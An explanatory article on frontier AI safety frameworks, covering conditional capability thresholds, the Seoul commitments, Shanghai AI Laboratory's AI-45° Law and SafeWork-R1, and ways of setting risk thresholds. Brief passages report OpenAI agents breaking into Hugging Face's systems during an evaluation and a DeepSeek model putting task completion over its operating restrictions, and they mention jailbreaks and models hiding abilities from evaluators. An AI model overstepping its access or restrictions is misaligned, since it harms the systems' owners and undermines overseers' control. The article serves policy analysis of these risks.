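# Frontier AI risk management frameworks that tie capability growth to matching safety measures

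## What frontier safety frameworks are and how they arose

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer explains how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Under most of these frameworks, the developer may train or release a more capable model only once it has stronger safety measures in place. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote the first ones in late 2023. Google DeepMind, Meta and several other developers followed, and in 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI produced a Chinese framework. The laboratory also follows a principle it calls the AI-45° Law, which says that capability and safety should improve at the same rate. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that legislation now draws on them.

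### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any model has reached. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of promises made by sixteen companies at the summit, similarly defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that equal or surpass the most advanced ones. Because these definitions depend on what other models can do, a model that qualified in 2024 may no longer qualify two years later.

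A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Many capabilities can be used for both benefit and harm. For example, the biological knowledge that speeds up drug discovery can also help someone make a weapon. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a dangerous capability or a model's tendency to deceive its users. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so the same hazard can carry very different risks. A model poses less risk when a few vetted scientists use it under supervision than when anyone can download it for free.

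Safeguards are measures that lower risk. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run filters that catch misuse, limit who has access, and protect their models' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere). The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk.

### The risk management cycle

Developers took much of their procedure from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers have managed severe risks for decades. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the usual risk management cycle to frontier AI. The first step is to identify risks. Staff and outside experts review the literature, probe the model without a fixed list of faults, and write out how a harm could come about. For example, a person with little training might use the model to learn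 how to grow a known pathogen.

In the analysis step, the developer then estimates how likely and how severe that outcome is, which in practice takes a lot of testing to measure how much the model helps. In the evaluation step, the developer compares the result with a threshold set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the developer moves to treatment, adding safeguards, estimating the residual risk and comparing it with the threshold again. Governance applies throughout and covers who conducts the tests, who may approve a release and who checks that the others have done their work.

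Frontier AI fits this cycle imperfectly. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, gives several reasons. Nuclear engineers can often start from the historical failure rates of components, but AI developers have little such history, so most of their risk estimates are qualitative and the numerical ones often rest on expert opinion. General-purpose models also have an open-ended range of uses, unlike a power station, which has one purpose. Aviation safety deals mainly with unintentional failure, whereas frontier AI developers spend more of their effort on deliberate misuse. They are also trying to prepare for abilities that no model has yet shown.

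For these reasons the frameworks mostly leave everyday problems to other company policies. The Forum thinks they suit risks with four features:

- the model adds to what existing tools already make possible;
- the harm could be severe and large in scale;
- there is a credible path to it, even if an unlikely one;
- it could strike too fast for a response, or be irreversible.

There is no agreed figure for "severe". For comparison, the Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophic event as one that kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. The Forum's members broadly agree on three areas of concern: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour by AI systems, including systems that speed up AI research itself. This is the developers' own account of what their frameworks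 are for, and a government or an outside critic might well define the scope more broadly.

### The conditional commitment

Most frameworks link ability to safeguards through a conditional commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place first". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, quotes an example from OpenAI. A model reaches the threshold OpenAI calls High if it can give a novice, meaning someone with only basic relevant training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI can deploy such a model only once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a still higher threshold, Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it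 plans a release.

Capability is a better trigger for safety measures than model size because the danger depends on what a model can do. Size is simpler to use, since it is easy to measure and the developer knows it before training begins. But two models of equal size can differ greatly in ability because of their data and training methods, and small models often come to match what only much larger ones could do a year or two earlier. A rule based on size would therefore require safety measures for some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones.

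The release date is a poor trigger too, because harm can occur earlier. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and employees may use it for months before the public does. Models can also cause damage during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain highly capable models. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before outside customers get access.

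The Frontier Model Forum also argues that a trigger based on ability lets a developer put off heavy safeguards until there is something to guard against, while giving it a clear signal to act when a dangerous ability comes close. But the safeguards then depend on the test. If evaluators fail to bring out what a model can do, the condition appears unmet and the safeguards never come into force.

### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

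METR introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, a "living document" on how the company would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), these were the only three companies that signed the Seoul summit commitments and already had detailed policies before the summit.

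The summit brought what had been a practice of three companies closer to an industry norm. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the best-known American developers, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

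Each signatory to the commitments promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close its models come to them. It also promised to take advice from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate, to explain how it chose the thresholds, and to give concrete examples of intolerable situations. Companies could define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place or deployment setting, as long as someone could tell whether a model had breached them.

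The signatories also promised to develop or deploy a model further only if they assessed that residual risk would stay below their thresholds. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy it at all if no mitigation could keep the risk that low.

The commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own residual risk, and it may change its approach if it publicly explains why. In the government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

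### Twelve policies and their common elements

More frameworks appeared as the deadline approached. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presented the company's new Frontier AI Framework as fulfilling its Seoul commitment. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page added signatories on 7 February 2025, and METR counts four later signatories. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

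Six of the original sixteen signatories are missing from that list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Some of the gap may be due to METR's criteria for what counts as a framework. The Frontier Model Forum had already counted "more than a dozen" firms with frameworks in June 2025, so the two bodies evidently count a little differently.

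METR identified nine elements that recur across the twelve policies:

- thresholds for dangerous capabilities (9 of the 12 policies);
- security measures for model weights (11);
- safeguards at deployment, such as limits on access (12);
- conditions for halting deployment (9);
- conditions for halting development (8);
- evaluations that aim to bring out a model's full abilities (7);
- a timetable for evaluations (9);
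- internal or external oversight of how the company carries out its policy (12);
- a procedure for updating the policy (12).

All twelve companies promise some safeguards, some oversight and some future revision of their policies. Fewer say when they would halt development, and five don't commit to testing for a model's full abilities, which is a serious gap in any policy whose requirements depend on test results. Only six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon's lacks only the conditions for halting development.

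METR's tally records only whether a policy contains an element, so a vague sentence about pausing counts the same as a detailed procedure. The tally is also not evidence that a company has followed its policy. The policies also differ in emphasis. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use, including unlawful discrimination, rather than focusing only on catastrophic risks, while xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmark scores more than most other companies.

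### The Shanghai framework and the current versions

METR's list contains no Chinese company. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the main Chinese document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute that trains its own models, and the UK government's press release describes Concordia AI as a Beijing-based social enterprise for AI safety and governance. The framework is guidance for developers of general-purpose AI at large, so it is more a proposal for how others should work than a company's promise about its own products.

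Its scope is also wider than the Forum's three areas. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* page lists misuse and loss of control, but also accidents in safety-critical infrastructure and "systemic" risks that arise when a technology spreads faster than institutions can adapt. The laboratory has tested models under this scheme twice. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported the first round in July 2025, and a report of the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave an update in February 2026.

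These were the main frameworks as of December 2026. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta are based on METR's December 2025 list, and either company may have revised its framework since.

| Organisation | Framework | First published | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 (beta) | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 |
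| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.0 (as of December 2025) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | No version number in METR's list (as of December 2025) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 (F1.0) | F1.5, February 2026 (new evaluation report) |

Anthropic has revised its policy most often. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has nine entries, five of them from 2026. The first of those five, in February, was a thorough rewrite that changed what the company promises to do on its own.

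OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still the newest published version, but Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a replacement was on the way. None appeared on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November. The company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is a separate document that explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When introducing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

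## The principle that safety should rise at the same rate as capability

Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed the AI-45° Law in December 2024, seven months before it and Concordia AI published their framework. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents the law as a guiding principle for reaching trustworthy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which researchers usually define as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The "law" is a rule that developers ought to follow, and the laboratory believes AI development has not followed it so far.

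### The diagonal and the room around it

The law can be drawn as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. If safety improves by one unit for every unit of capability, the path climbs at 45 degrees. Yang and colleagues place current AI below this diagonal because work on capability has outpaced work on safety, and they call such AI "crippled."

*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later position paper from the same laboratory, restated the law to allow temporary departures on either side of the line. According to the paper, persistent dips below the line raise the risk of catastrophic misalignment, meaning that a powerful system pursues ends its makers never intended, while rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation". The restated law doesn't quantify "temporary" or "persistent", so two people judging the same year of progress could disagree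 about whether a developer had broken it.

The upper limit is unusual, since most safety rules set only a minimum. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), likewise gives development and security equal weight while making innovation the first priority.

Sun and colleagues plotted scores from the benchmark website aiben.ch to show that safety lags behind capability. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, scored much higher on capability than on safety. In the laboratory's July 2025 evaluations, Chen and colleagues also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined among newly released models.

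More recent evidence is mixed. In November 2026, Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reported the safety company's assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1. Fangcun found that the model was much safer than earlier DeepSeek models and came close to the leading closed models in several areas. But it sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following its operating restrictions. A developer can therefore close the gap on some measures of safety while a newer problem emerges, in this case the conduct of autonomous agents.

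### What "more safety" would consist of

Yang and colleagues describe progress in safety through a scheme they call the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI. They took the idea from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who ranks causal reasoning in three steps: noticing that things go together, predicting what an action will do, and working out what would have happened otherwise. The Causal Ladder has three layers too:

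- approximate alignment, where developers train a model on examples and human preferences until its behaviour resembles what people want;
- the intervenable layer, where people can check the model's reasoning and correct or stop it as it works;
- the reflectable layer, where the model examines its own reasoning and foresees the consequences of what it might do.

With approximate alignment, an AI agent that looks after a company's servers refuses an order to wipe the backups because it has learned to refuse such orders. If the agent is also intervenable, an engineer can read its plan and stop it before a harmful command runs. A reflectable agent would work out for itself that an innocent-looking command would disable the backups, even if nothing similar had come up in training.

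Yang and colleagues also define five levels of trustworthiness, for perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. The levels rise with the responsibility people might give a system, from reading its inputs correctly to working alongside people and other AI systems. Sun and colleagues later drew up a different set of five levels, which keeps alignment and intervention but divides reflection into three. At the lowest reflective level, a model imitates behaviour already known to be safe. At the next, its safety mechanisms adapt to new threats, and at the highest, it can prove mathematically that its safety guarantees hold.

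On this account, more safety means better kinds of protection as well as fewer bad answers. Sun and colleagues put the standard methods of recent years, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, on the lowest of their five levels. The levels can rank a model that an engineer can interrupt as safer than one that has only learned to refuse, but they don't measure how much safer it is. Without that measurement, no one can check whether safety and capability rise together along a 45-degree line.

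### Three meanings of "matching"

People who want safety to match capability can mean at least three things. They may want safety to improve as fast as capability. They may want current safeguards to be adequate for what a model can do now. Or they may want safety research to stay far enough ahead that scientists know how to make a system safe before anyone builds it.

Suppose a company's new model is much better at virology than its last one. Someone who wants safety and capability to rise at the same rate would ask whether safety has improved as much since the last model. Someone who wants enough safeguards would ask whether the new model could still help a person make a weapon despite its filters and access limits. Someone who wants safety research to stay ahead of capability would ask whether the company understood how to control such a model before training began. The answers can easily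 differ, because safety might have improved a lot and still be inadequate, or barely improved and still be sufficient if the previous model had more protection than it needed.

Read literally, the AI-45° Law calls for safety and capability to improve at the same rate. The conditional commitments of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta require sufficient safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, but none sets a rate at which safety must improve. A model can make great progress in mathematics without triggering any of these commitments, while a small gain in biology that takes it over a threshold may require months of work on safeguards.

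The Shanghai framework also calls for enough safeguards, even though the same laboratory helped write it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face restrictions on further development or release.

The framework has since reached version 2.0. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adopt its red and yellow lines for models whose weights anyone can download. Concordia AI produced the document with Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai. They argue that open-weight models need a different margin of safety, with more cautious triggers, because a developer who has released the weights can no longer monitor use, restrict access or withdraw the model. Two equally capable models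 with identical training can therefore need different amounts of protection if only one is open-weight. This is consistent with aiming for enough safeguards, but a graph that plots only a model's own capability and safety can't show the difference.

No framework discussed so far makes a lead in safety research a condition for building more capable models, but some scientists have asked for something close to this. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that Chinese and international scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, said in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* that safety researchers mostly look for and fix weaknesses after a product exists, an approach he called "increasingly inadequate".

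Existing frameworks leave a little room for preparation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they differ in the buffers they set between evaluations and thresholds. A buffer lets a developer start work on safeguards before a model becomes dangerous, but it only helps the developer prepare for one expected model, which is much less than a general lead in safety science.

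### Problems with equal rates

The law seems to have drawn little published criticism from outside the laboratory, but simple arithmetic shows where reading it literally causes problems. The numbers in the next few paragraphs are invented for illustration.

Neither the capability axis nor the safety axis has an agreed unit. Suppose a new model raises its capability score from 50 to 60 and cuts its unsafe answers from 10% to 1%. Safe answers have risen by 9 percentage points and capability by 10 points, so the model's path is just below 45 degrees. But in relative terms, unsafe answers have become ten times rarer while the capability score has risen by a fifth, which puts safety far ahead. Both descriptions are correct, and stretching either axis changes the slope, so a developer can choose units that make progress look balanced.

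Equal rates also preserve whatever gap exists at the start. If capability rises from 20 to 80 and safety from 10 to 70, each has gained 60 points and the slope is exactly 45 degrees, but safety is still 10 points behind. The laboratory could answer that a model should be on the diagonal, not just moving parallel to it, and its talk of dips below the line suggests that it thinks of the law this way. But that makes the unit problem worse, because comparing gains would no longer be enough, and 60 points of safety would have to mean the same as 60 points of capability. The chart of capability and safety scores from aiben.ch has this problem, since scoring 80 on one exam and 60 on a different one doesn't necessarily mean that a model's safety is 20 points behind its capability.

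The need for safety may grow faster than capability. For example, an agent that takes 100 actions a day and makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 actions will make about one every hundred days. If its successor takes 10,000 actions a day with the same error rate, it will make about one a day. To get back to one every hundred days, its developer must cut the error rate to one in a million, a hundredfold improvement. Even that is enough only if each mistake does no more damage than before, which is doubtful if the new agent has access to more important systems.

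The principle can also require unnecessary safety measures. A model that gets better at translating poetry probably needs no extra protection against catastrophe, but under this principle its protection would still have to increase. A rule based on the speed of improvement doesn't account for what the new capability is for, which largely determines the danger.

### The reply that thresholds do the work

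The best defence of the AI-45° Law is that it expresses a general commitment to keep safety from falling behind capability, and that nobody applies it literally. Chen and colleagues describe their July 2025 evaluations as "guided by" the law, but they judged the models against red and yellow lines and didn't calculate a slope for any of them. On this view, evaluators use the thresholds to make decisions based on the general commitment.

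Sun and colleagues' own procedure, which they call "safe-by-coevolution", supports this defence. It works like a proof by induction:

1. A developer verifies that the first system is within a defined safety margin.
2. The developer then makes sure that each upgrade stays within that margin, using simulated attacks and feedback from failures.
3. If every upgrade passes, safety carries over from one version to the next for as long as development continues.

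The second step is the weak point because an upgrade may introduce a danger that the original margin didn't cover. For such cases, Sun and colleagues add a "reset-and-recover" mechanism, in which development halts, the developer redefines the margin in light of the new threat, and work resumes only from a newly verified version.

This defence answers most of the objections. A safety margin depends on the level of risk, so a gap that existed from the start would count as a failure. A developer who has to restore the margin after each upgrade must add as much protection as the upgrade requires, whether or not that equals the gain in capability. The developer can also judge whether a model gives serious help with a weapon without converting that help into points of safety.

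Thresholds also have measurement problems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the main companies' thresholds differ substantially in scope and specificity. But thresholds don't require developers to work out how much safety matches a given amount of capability. This defence therefore leaves the 45-degree angle with no role in decisions, and a developer could follow the whole procedure without the graph.

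### SafeWork-R1

The laboratory has also tried to show that one model can improve in both respects. In July 2025 it introduced a reasoning model that handles text and images, described in Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025). The team started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an existing model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gave it further training in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of long reasoning, many of them produced by more capable models.
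2. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The team first worked on general ability alone, then on safety, values and general ability together.
3. A further round of reinforcement learning that favoured shorter reasoning, because reasoning models often go through harmful material on the way to a safe answer.
4. Training in web search, during which the model also learned to state how confident it was.

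In the second stage, the team built up general ability first, then kept safety as part of the training. It chose this order because it had noticed that models tend to lose safe behaviour when they go on to train on difficult problems, and that a more capable model is better at spotting danger in a complicated request.

Three other models, which the team called verifiers, graded answers for safety, values and knowledge. The safety verifier learned from labelled examples that included unnecessary refusals, so that SafeWork-R1 couldn't earn high marks by turning everyone away. In the second stage, the total reward was a weighted sum:

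Total reward = w₁ × visual focus + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × format + w₄ × task performance

The team kept the four weights on comparable scales so that no single goal would dominate.

For the search stage, the team used a different method that adjusted the balance automatically. With one constraint, it optimised R + λ(U − η), where R is the reward for accuracy, U measures reliability (how well the model's confidence agrees with its correctness) and η is the minimum for U, set at 0.9. Whenever U falls below η, the weight λ grows and training puts more emphasis on reliability. Although the project was meant to realise the AI-45° Law, the team set a minimum for reliability rather than requiring it to rise at the same rate as accuracy.

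These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | What it measures | Base model | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Safe responses to harmful requests with images | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | Telling safe situations from unsafe ones | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| XSTest-Safe | Answering harmless questions that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| SIUO | Handling text and images that are harmless apart but risky together | 38.2 | 90.5 |
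| Safety average | The four tests above | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| Reasoning average | Five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| IF-Eval | Following explicit instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |

The laboratory's main claim is that safety improved by an average of 46.54%. That appears to be a relative gain, since the average in the table rises by 25.8 percentage points. The improvement is still large, and it puts SafeWork-R1 ahead of GPT-4.1, which had the highest average of the rival models on these four tests, at 84.1%. About half of the safety gain comes from one test, SIUO. Half of the 7.7-point gain in reasoning also comes from one test, a set of olympiad problems on which the score rose from 40.4% to 59.9%.

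Shanghai AI Lab says that SafeWork-R1's progress achieves the AI-45° Law, evidently meaning that both its safety and reasoning scores rose. The average scores, however, did not rise along a 45-degree line. The base model was already close to the diagonal, with 63.4 for safety and 61.2 for reasoning. SafeWork-R1 improved at an angle of about 73 degrees and finished about 20 points above the diagonal, in the region where, according to the law, innovation may stall. This doesn't show that the model is too safe, because the two averages come from unrelated tests and the angle means little without common units.

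### Whether safety training costs capability

Some researchers think that safety training makes models worse at other things. Shanghai AI Lab cites the example of *Safety Tax* (2025) by Huang and colleagues, which claims in its subtitle that safety alignment makes large reasoning models "less reasonable". The laboratory presents SafeWork-R1 as evidence that safety and capability can improve together.

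The results support only the conclusion that a developer can raise a model's safety and capability scores by training it for both. They can't rule out that the safety training limited the capability gains, because the model also learned from more capable models and went through a phase devoted to general ability. It might have reasoned even better without the safety training. To find out, the team would need to compare it with a model that received only the capability training, but the main score tables compare it with the base model and other companies' models.

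One result does suggest that safety training can reduce capability. SafeWork-R1's score for following instructions fell by 11.4 points. Shanghai AI Lab describes this as "no significant drop", which is hard to accept because the fall is larger than the average gain in reasoning. Any of the four training stages might have caused the fall, so it isn't clear that safety training did.

The experiments also found an example of the trade-off in other companies' models. In tests of search, GPT-4.1 was right more often than the older GPT-4o (49% against 36%), but its reliability score was lower (0.54 against 0.71). SafeWork-R1 improved on its base model in both accuracy (from 26% to 43%) and reliability (from 0.56 to 0.75), so the trade-off isn't inevitable, at least for this kind of reliability.

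In the laboratory's February 2026 update, Liu and colleagues reported defences that improve safety "without compromising core capabilities". One is a system in which an attacking team and a defending team work on software flaws so that the defenders learn to patch them automatically. Such a defence can avoid much of the trade-off between safety and capability because it adds protection around a model without retraining it to refuse more often.

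### What SafeWork-R1 shows about catastrophic risk

The jailbreak tests, in which attackers use tricks to get round a model's safety training, are closer to serious misuse than the safety benchmarks are. In attacks spread over several turns of conversation, SafeWork-R1 gave harmless responses 90.2% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the base model and 81.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the team scored these responses with its own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training, and a model tends to score well on a verifier it was trained to satisfy. When team members read some of the conversations, they also found that the verifier didn't always give a high harm score to answers with harmful content. The true rate of harmless responses may therefore be lower.

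These tests mostly measure how a model responds to dangerous requests and whether its answers reflect human values. They don't measure how much it could help a determined person build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or whether it would hide its abilities from evaluators. Frontier safety frameworks focus mainly on those risks. Some of the capability gains might also matter for misuse. For example, SafeWork-R1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 50.5% to 59.6%.

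Safety that comes from training can also disappear after release if a developer publishes the model's weights. Tse and colleagues note that attackers can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, and that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them by accident. The model would still have its scientific knowledge, so it could lose most of its measured safety while keeping most of its capability.

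## How thresholds are defined and set

Developers decide when a model needs stronger safeguards by comparing it with a threshold set in advance. They can define the threshold by what the model can do, by how much harm it is likely to cause, or by how much it would contribute to a particular catastrophe. The choice matters because a model can cross one kind of threshold while staying well below another.

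### Capability, risk and outcome

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever ability causes it. An outcome-based threshold is defined by a catastrophe the developer wants to prevent. A model crosses it by contributing enough to a scenario that would lead to that catastrophe.

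Suppose a developer worries that criminals could use its new model to black out a city. It could say that the model needs stronger safeguards if any of these is true (the numbers are invented):

- **Capability threshold:** the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help.
- **Risk threshold:** releasing the model raises the yearly chance of a blackout costing over $1 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points.
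- **Outcome-based threshold:** the model would substantially contribute to a scenario in which criminals shut down the grid.

Evaluators can check the capability threshold by building a practice network and letting the model attack it. For the risk threshold, they would also have to estimate how many criminals would try the attack, how many could get access to the model, and how quickly engineers would restore the power. For the outcome-based threshold, experts list the steps of the attack, identify where attackers usually get stuck, and test whether the model gets them past those points.

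Now suppose the developer gives the model only to fifty vetted security firms. Its abilities haven't changed, so it still crosses the capability threshold, but the chance of a blackout may now be too small to cross the risk threshold. The outcome-based result could also change, because under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its framework, assessors judge a model in the setting where Meta plans to deploy it.

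Developers' labels can be misleading. Meta calls its levels "risk thresholds" but defines them by a model's contribution to a scenario and sets no limit on the probability of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) pointed out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that OpenAI had used the same term for capability levels in its first framework.

Regulators also use compute thresholds, which are based on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. Compute has the same weaknesses as model size, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and capability to decide which need more safeguards.

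### Using risk to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, think that a risk threshold is the best standard in principle because it deals directly with harm to society. But capabilities are much easier to test, so they recommend using a risk threshold to help choose the capability threshold:

1. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. It builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm.
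3. It uses the risk model to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

In the blackout example, the developer might calculate that the added risk would pass 0.1 percentage points once a model could break into a well-defended network in one out of five attempts. Evaluators would then only need to measure the model's success rate. Nuclear regulators in the United States similarly use overall safety goals to decide what equipment and procedures power plants need.

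Measuring risk in expected deaths or economic losses lets a developer compare different dangers on the same scale. A developer that sets its capability thresholds separately may be strict about biological threats and lax about cyberattacks without realising it. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict if, for instance, the people who would misuse a model have no access to it.

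A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after spending heavily on a model, that its risk is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to underestimate that risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among outside assessors. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how much a model helps with having the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it, so that nobody controls the final figure.

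Koessler and colleagues don't want risk estimates alone to determine decisions. Crossing a risk threshold might instead oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough tests. A company might also keep a capability threshold that appears to allow too much risk, if the capability has large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. That flexibility makes sense while estimates are poor, but it again allows some of the self-serving judgement that the risk threshold was supposed to prevent. Having regulators set the limits would reduce this problem, and Koessler and colleagues consider them the most legitimate bodies to do so.

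### ALARP and the zone between two limits

Many industries use two risk thresholds. A risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below the lower one needs no further action. The operator must make any risk between the two "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and has spread to the nuclear, aerospace and maritime industries.

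In the British nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. If a plant's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a cheap new filter would halve it, the operator can't refuse to install the filter just because the risk is already below the upper limit.

Requiring risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would prevent AI developers from treating a threshold as a target. A model slightly below the upper limit would still need any safeguard that reduced risk at a reasonable cost. Koessler and colleagues report that critics call ALARP vague and say it can encourage excessive caution and stifle innovation. The vagueness would probably be worse for AI because a developer can hardly judge whether a safeguard's cost is disproportionate without knowing roughly how much risk it removes.

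### Why rare harms are hard to estimate

Some industries set thresholds at extremely low probabilities of failure. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers can't demonstrate comparably low probabilities because they have so few past incidents to count.

To show with 95% confidence that a catastrophe has less than a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a developer relying on the record alone would need about 3,000 years without one. Five years without one would rule out only yearly chances above about 45%. Both figures assume that the chance stays constant, which it won't, because models, attackers and defences all change.

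Risk models and expert judgement can fill part of the gap, but both can miss dangers nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which are more common than catastrophes.

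Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan look to nuclear energy, aviation and other dangerous industries for lessons, but those industries accept different levels of risk. According to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, so a developer could cite precedents for limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

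How strict a limit is also depends on what it covers. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI developer that divided cyber risk into ten scenarios and applied its original limit to each would allow ten times as much risk overall.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) found that developers often leave their reasons for choosing a threshold implicit. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that Anthropic had said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. Anthropic kept a more detailed list of worrying capabilities but shared it only with selected organisations. Withholding the details may prevent misuse, but it also prevents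 most outsiders from judging whether the threshold is set correctly.

### The red and yellow lines

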